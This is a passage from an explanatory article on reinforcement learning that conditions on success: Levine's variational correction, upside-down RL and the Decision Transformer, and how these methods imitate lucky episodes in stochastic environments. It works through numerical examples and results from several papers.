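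An agent that conditions on optimality therefore gambles with a probability of about 0.94. Given that it gambles, its calculated chance of winning is 0.9996 instead of 0.1. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the events' true probabilities. An agent with even a little such influence would use it to avoid the bad results of risky actions.

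The remedy is to hold the world's probabilities at their true values and vary only the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions. An action's weight then depends on its expected reward, so the gamble's weight is e¹, or about 2.7.

| Method | Probability of taking the sure payment | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Condition everything on optimality | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Hold the world's probabilities fixed | 0.98 | 0.02 |

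The corrected agent still gambles occasionally because it maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its own actions, so acting unpredictably adds to its objective. The entropy term matters less when rewards are larger.

The uncorrected method is also sensitive to units. If the same payments were 0.5 and 1 instead of 5 and 10, the weights would be about 1.65 for the sure payment and 1.17 for the gamble, so the agent would favour the sure payment instead. With the correction, the agent favours the sure payment at any scale.

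Levine shows that the correction is an instance of variational inference, a standard approximation technique, but admits that giving up plain conditioning is a little unsatisfying. The correction also makes the assumption of success less important, since the agent now ranks actions by expected reward, as in ordinary decision theory. Engineers use this form widely. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) describes the objective in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models as expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty applies only to the model's own choices.

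### Learning to produce a desired return

The fault came back in a family of learning systems that take success as an instruction. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down reinforcement learning". Many reinforcement-learning systems estimate how much reward each action will bring, whereas an upside-down system receives the desired reward as an input and learns which action goes with it. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) put the proposal into practice, and *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) developed much the same idea. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works as follows:

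1. Researchers collect records of past episodes, such as games, with the situation, action and reward at each step.
2. They label each step with the total reward from that point to the end of the episode, called the *return-to-go*.
3. A neural network learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label.
4. To use the system, someone enters a desired return, and the system takes whatever action the network predicts.

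The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closer to imitation than to the usual methods, because the system never estimates the value of a situation. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) points out that, with unlimited data, the network would learn exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. Its probability of taking an action would be that action's frequency in the records, multiplied by the desired return's frequency after that action and divided by the return's overall frequency.

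The desired return is a goal rather than a forecast. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) says that users generally set it *above* the highest return theoretically possible, to push the system towards better behaviour. Bayes' theorem can't be applied to a return that never occurs, so the network has to extrapolate from the returns in its records.

### Imitating the lucky

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on a gambling task with three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The records came from an agent that chose at random. Of the episodes that paid exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A system that imitates these episodes will average

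2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data cannot help, because the proportions in the records are already correct. The researchers also used a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. They compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions, and with ESPER, their own fix. The best possible average is 1 in both tasks.

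| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000. A third task was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. ESPER scored 0.99. The paper reports the Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text.

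ESPER sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict chance events. It labels every episode with its group's average return and trains the network on those labels. In the choice between the sure payment of 5 and the gamble on 10, one group would contain the sure payments, with an average of 5, and another would contain all the gambles, won or lost, with an average of 1. A request for a high return would then lead to the sure payment.

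Paster and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can reliably produce the result it is asked for only if assuming that result doesn't change the probabilities of chance events. This is Levine's remedy in another form. "Reliably" here means every time. The exam student can't reliably produce a pass, because her result depends partly on luck, but it isn't a mistake for her to pursue one.

### Rare targets and repeated rounds

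Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how much chance the method can tolerate. In their analysis, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the average return falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the highest probability, at any step, that an action does not have its usual result, α is the share of recorded episodes that reach the target, and H is the number of steps. With a single step and an ε of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half of the recorded episodes reach the target. If only 2% reach it, the limit is 0.52, which guarantees very little. Rare targets are risky because the few episodes that reach them may have done so by accident.

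A more modest target often helps, but not always. In another of their examples, every episode returns either 0 or 1. A good action succeeds 90% of the time, but the recorded agent used it in only 10% of episodes. A bad action succeeds 10% of the time, and the agent used it in the other 90%. Each action therefore produces a success in 9% of all episodes. A system told to get 1 takes each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of episodes, while always taking the good action would succeed in 90%.

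In that example, the system could improve by collecting new records with its new policy and learning again, as the exam student does when she repeats her calculation. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that repetition can fail when a system must obey several commands. In the paper, an agent is told to reach state A or state B, equally often, and has one action suited to each, which works with probability 0.6.

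The best policy always takes the action suited to the requested outcome and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the system starts by acting at random. Of the episodes that end in A, 60% used the action suited to A, so the system learns to take that action only 60% of the time when told to reach A. It then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. For the next round, it pools all its episodes regardless of instruction. Because it has used each action equally often across both instructions, it learns the same 60% again. Even if it starts with the best policy, its success rate drops to 52% after one round. The exam student avoids this because she has only one goal, so her improvement in each round carries over to the next.

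### How far later work has removed the fault

Researchers have fixed this problem in particular systems, but the basic method still has it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists imitating lucky episodes among the method's fundamental limitations.

The fault has also reappeared in newer designs. A 2024 variant of the Decision Transformer uses worst-case returns as labels to prepare for hostile opponents. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, tested it on a game in which a safe action always pays 8. Against the best opponent, a risky action pays 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, an average of 6. The 2024 system overrated the risky action because of the rare 15. Tang and colleagues' system averages over chance events before it labels the records, and it had the best worst-case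 results across five small games. However, computing those averages requires estimating the values of situations, which upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to avoid.

One recent repair, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), addresses a problem other than luck: these systems cannot combine the good parts of different episodes.

Russo explains why practitioners keep setting high targets despite the danger. One example has 100 options with payoffs between 0 and 1. One option reliably yields about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, usually yielding close to 0 or 1. Suppose an agent counts a payoff as a success only if it exceeds some threshold.

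| Threshold | Chance that the reliable option exceeds it | Chance that a typical volatile option exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the reliable option looks about three times as good as a volatile one, so the agent shifts towards it faster than if it compared their averages, 0.9 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.99, the volatile options look about four times as good as the reliable one, and imitating success makes the agent worse.

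Luck matters less where actions have predictable results. When a language model writes, each action just adds a piece of text, so, as Russo notes, the model can reproduce a successful answer by making the same choices. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that the method comes close to the best behaviour when chance plays a small enough part, but find that it can be unstable elsewhere. They offer no new repair, but point out that Schmidhuber's original paper had already reserved the simple method for worlds without chance and suggested using expected returns in others. The exam student would then be told to secure a 0.20 chance of passing, which she could do by studying, even if she then failed.
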